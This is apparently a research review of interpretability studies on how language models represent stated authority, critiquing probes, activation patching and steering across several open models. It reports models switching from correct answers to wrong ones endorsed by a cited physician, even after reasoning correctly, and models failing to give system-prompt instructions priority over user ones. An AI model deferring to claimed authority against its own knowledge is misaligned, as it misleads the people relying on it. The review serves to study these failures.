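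These percentages are easy to misread because the formula adds the changes in both groups and divides by the original gap between them. Suppose the original rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and the exchange moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, a closure of 75%, but each group moves only 37.5% of the way to the other's original rate. If the groups fully exchanged behaviour, the score would be 200%. The coordinates therefore account for about a third of authority's effect in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo, and the rest must reach the answer some other way.

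The effect is also less specific to authority in some models. In Llama and OLMo, it was only 2.9 and 2.2 times as large, respectively, as the effect of the strongest control direction drawn from real variation in the activations.

Exchanging more directions at once had a larger effect, but the researchers learned little from it. In Qwen, exchanging one direction moved the model's behaviour on a prompt 33% of the way to its behaviour on the partner prompt, and exchanging two moved it 69%. But when the researchers shuffled the high- and low-authority labels and fitted two directions to the shuffled labels, exchanging those directions had at least as large an effect in all 99 attempts.

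### What carries over to other prompts

Within the colour task, directions from several kinds of cue were interchangeable. A direction that Shih and colleagues computed from the credibility of a source also steered responses to prompts that varied the wording, the cited evidence or the number of people who agreed. However, changing a first-person statement from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's choices by only about 0.01, and the resulting direction had little effect on any kind of prompt. This fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that several models give much less weight to a user's own assurance than to an outside source.

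Directions carried over less well to a new subject. The researchers built a second task about what objects are made of and repeated the exchange in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Gap closed with the task's own directions | Gap closed with the other task's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57% | 9% |
| Colours | 74% | 21% |

The 74% and the 68% above come from separate runs. The tasks also used different prompts to estimate their directions, so the subject may not be the only reason for the drop.

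The researchers then kept the directions from the materials task and inserted coordinates taken from colour prompts, which closed 68% of the gap. The paper describes this as a transfer of authority values between tasks. That seems generous, because inserting the average high or low value from either task worked about as well (70% and 77%). The individual colour prompts therefore contributed nothing useful beyond a number in roughly the right range.

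A third experiment used facts about states and countries. A direction derived from one subject separated high-authority from low-authority prompts about the other almost perfectly at all 28 layers, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But exchanging coordinates along that direction at any single layer shifted the model's choices by at most 0.038, whereas changing the wording shifted them by 0.45 to 0.49.

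Near-perfect decoding isn't surprising, since the two kinds of prompt contain different words. The tiny effect of the edits is less informative than it looks, because they used a direction from another subject and only one layer, and either restriction could have weakened them. The researchers haven't tried repeated exchanges on these facts.

The influence of stated authority on the answer was easily weakened. When the researchers added redundant statements to the prompts, such as saying that each entity is itself, the effect of the authority wording fell from about 0.45 to 0.12 for one subject and from 0.49 to 0.07 for the other. Irrelevant padding weakened the effect similarly, although the authority wording was still there and easy to decode.

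### Does authority erase the right answer?

Joswin and colleagues looked at a later stage, when the model is about to name an option. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B the same kind of medical questions that Mammen and colleagues used, with a hint after the options and an instruction to reply with one letter. When the hint said that a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy on questions the models had got right before fell to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma.

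One study used the logit lens at the last token to find the layer from which the hinted letter consistently scored higher than the correct one, which was layer 17 in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 28 in Gemma. The study also used probes trained on prompts without hints to identify the correct letter. On questions where the physician's hint flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

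The probe results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that authority erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. On prompts without hints, the correct letter is usually also the letter the model is about to write, so a probe at the last token could succeed by reading the coming output. Such a probe will predict the hinted letter when the output changes to it. The correct answer could still be present in a direction that the probe never learned, or at another token. Training new probes on the prompts with hints would test this.

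One of the paper's examples also indicates that the model still had the relevant knowledge when given a physician's hint. Gemma had to predict urine values for a diabetic patient. When asked to reason step by step, it worked out the same correct physiology with and without the hint, but with the hint it then picked an option that contradicted its reasoning.

Joswin and colleagues also report that authority can't be reduced to one vector. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the prompt without a hint, at the last token of the takeover layer, reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. The average of these vectors reproduced at most 7%. But for a single question, the calculation is

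$$h_{\text{no hint}}+(h_{\text{physician}}-h_{\text{no hint}})=h_{\text{physician}}$$

The intervention is therefore activation patching. It inserts an activation that already favours the hinted letter, so most answers were bound to flip. Averaging over questions mixes hints for A, B, C and D, so information about the letter largely cancels out. The failure of the average shows that it can't specify which letter to choose, but doesn't rule out a general direction for trust, which might work at an earlier layer or on a prompt that still contains the hint.

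Mammen and colleagues found some evidence for such a direction. They took about 100 questions, each answered correctly once in the style of an expert and once in the style of a novice, and computed the mean difference in activations between the two styles. For example, the expert's answer about gene editing used phrases like "precise double-stranded breaks", while the novice's compared it to find-and-replace in a word processor. Subtracting this vector made models more accurate when a physician endorsed the wrong answer, even though the prompts used to compute it didn't name anyone's profession. Expert prose and expert credentials may therefore share a representation.

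The evidence is not strong yet. One of the novice answers opens with "In my class, we talked about", which identifies the speaker as a novice even without a label. The paper also doesn't report a control using a random vector. The researchers found the middle third of the layers most effective but didn't compare layers systematically.

### Why the reported layers differ

The results on sources and claims come from very different depths:

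| Study | Model | Token | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Chopra, change of speaker | Qwen3.5-27B | Words of the cue | 5 of 64 | 0.08 |
| Kumar and Chopra, change of speaker | OLMo-3.1-32B | Words of the cue | 22 of 64 | 0.34 |
| Kumar and Chopra, change of speaker | GPT-OSS-20B | Words of the cue | 16 of 24 | 0.67 |
| Shih and colleagues, exchange | Qwen2.5-7B | Last prompt token | 10–24 of 28 | 0.36–0.86 |
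| Joswin and colleagues, takeover by the hinted letter | Llama-3.1-8B | Last prompt token | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Joswin and colleagues, takeover by the hinted letter | Gemma-2-9B | Last prompt token | 28 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Joswin and colleagues, takeover by the hinted letter | Qwen3-8B | Last prompt token | 29 of 36 | 0.81 |

The choice of token probably explains much of the contrast between Qwen3.5 and the results that point to late layers. At the endorsed answer, the words "verified source" are only a few tokens back, so attention can combine the claim with its source in the first layers. An edit there also changes the information available to every later layer. The last prompt token is further away, and this information reaches it only in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shih and colleagues found that both how well authority could be read from the last prompt token and how much edits there mattered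 rose after layer 16 and peaked around layers 18 to 20.

However, Kumar and Chopra edited the words of the cue in all three of their models, on the same task, and used layers at relative depths of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.67. So at least some of the variation in depth must come from the models rather than the choice of token, unless the search missed better layers. That is possible, because they tested the edit at only five neighbouring layers in each model.

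The effect of the task is unknown because nobody has yet held the model and the token fixed while changing the task from trivia to colours or medical questions.

The very early result also needs checking. According to the main text, Kumar and Chopra computed Qwen3.5's authority direction at layer 5 from the token of the endorsed answer. An appendix instead describes measuring all prompts at the first word of the reply, because the neutral prompts contain no endorsement. If the main text is right, the comparison at layer 5 may partly reflect different words at the measured position. If the appendix is right, the choice of token doesn't explain why the layer is so early. Running the exchange at each layer of one model, first at the claim and then at the last prompt token, would show whether the token position explains the early layer.

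### Authority of role

An instruction's position in the prompt can also give it authority. Developers generally expect instructions in the system prompt to override the user's, but models don't always follow this priority.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents and uses stated authority by giving it instructions that can't both be followed, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, attributed to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority.

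At each layer, probes at the last prompt token predicted which instruction the model would follow. Their scores rose quickly and levelled off near layer 10 of 32, with an AUC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict. These scores are weak evidence on their own, because Zeng pooled the three possible outcomes (following either instruction or neither) into one AUC. If one outcome made up 90% of replies and the other two 5% each, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave those percentages would score about 0.93. The rise up to layer 10 is therefore more informative than the level it reaches.

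The probe directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another but had near-zero similarity to those for system–user conflicts. Zeng infers that models represent social and system–user authority separately. When Zeng added the difference between activations for the two kinds of conflict to a system–user prompt, the model's answers got shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng describes this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. A simpler explanation is that the vector shortens answers. The test also used only one question, about the capital of China.

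Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, wording and style. They measured how often a model followed the system prompt, then subtracted how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message. A positive score means that the system role adds authority:

| Model | Effect of the system role |
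|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Gemma-3's score has a simple explanation, because its chat template puts the system prompt inside the user's message.

The researchers also made the system prompt sound more commanding by describing it as locked and as taking "absolute priority over any user input". This raised compliance by 0.27 in GPT-OSS but had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts overall. Yet Llama-3.1-8B deferred most to the physician in Joswin and colleagues' experiment, so a model can respond strongly to credentials stated in the text while ignoring the authority claimed by the system prompt.

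Llama's activations still predicted which side would win. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three kinds of linear probe on the same activations at the last prompt token:

| Probe | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference, corrected for the spread within each group | 26 | 0.97 |

A classifier given only the instructions and wordings present in the prompt scored 0.80, practically as good as the simplest probe. Changing only the type of probe moved the best layer from 14 to 26, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that a decision is "at" the layer where one probe peaks. The three directions also had average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30 with one another, so low similarity between probes, like that in Zeng's comparison, doesn't prove that they detect different things.

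The most accurate type of probe was poor at steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama follow the system on four of the conflicts by adding vectors at layer 12. Without steering, the model followed the system in 13.2% of coherent replies, the only ones counted. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, although the model still almost never followed the system in two of the eight combinations of conflict and role. Some replies were also wrongly scored as successes. For example, the scoring script accepted a future-tense reply that should have been in the present tense, because it contained no past-tense verbs.

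The probes may not have found a general signal for who is in charge. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged 0.68 on new examples from that category and 0.50 on other categories, which is chance. In GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. A probe that predicts whether the model will follow the system's instruction when instructions about JSON conflict may only detect that the model is about to write JSON.
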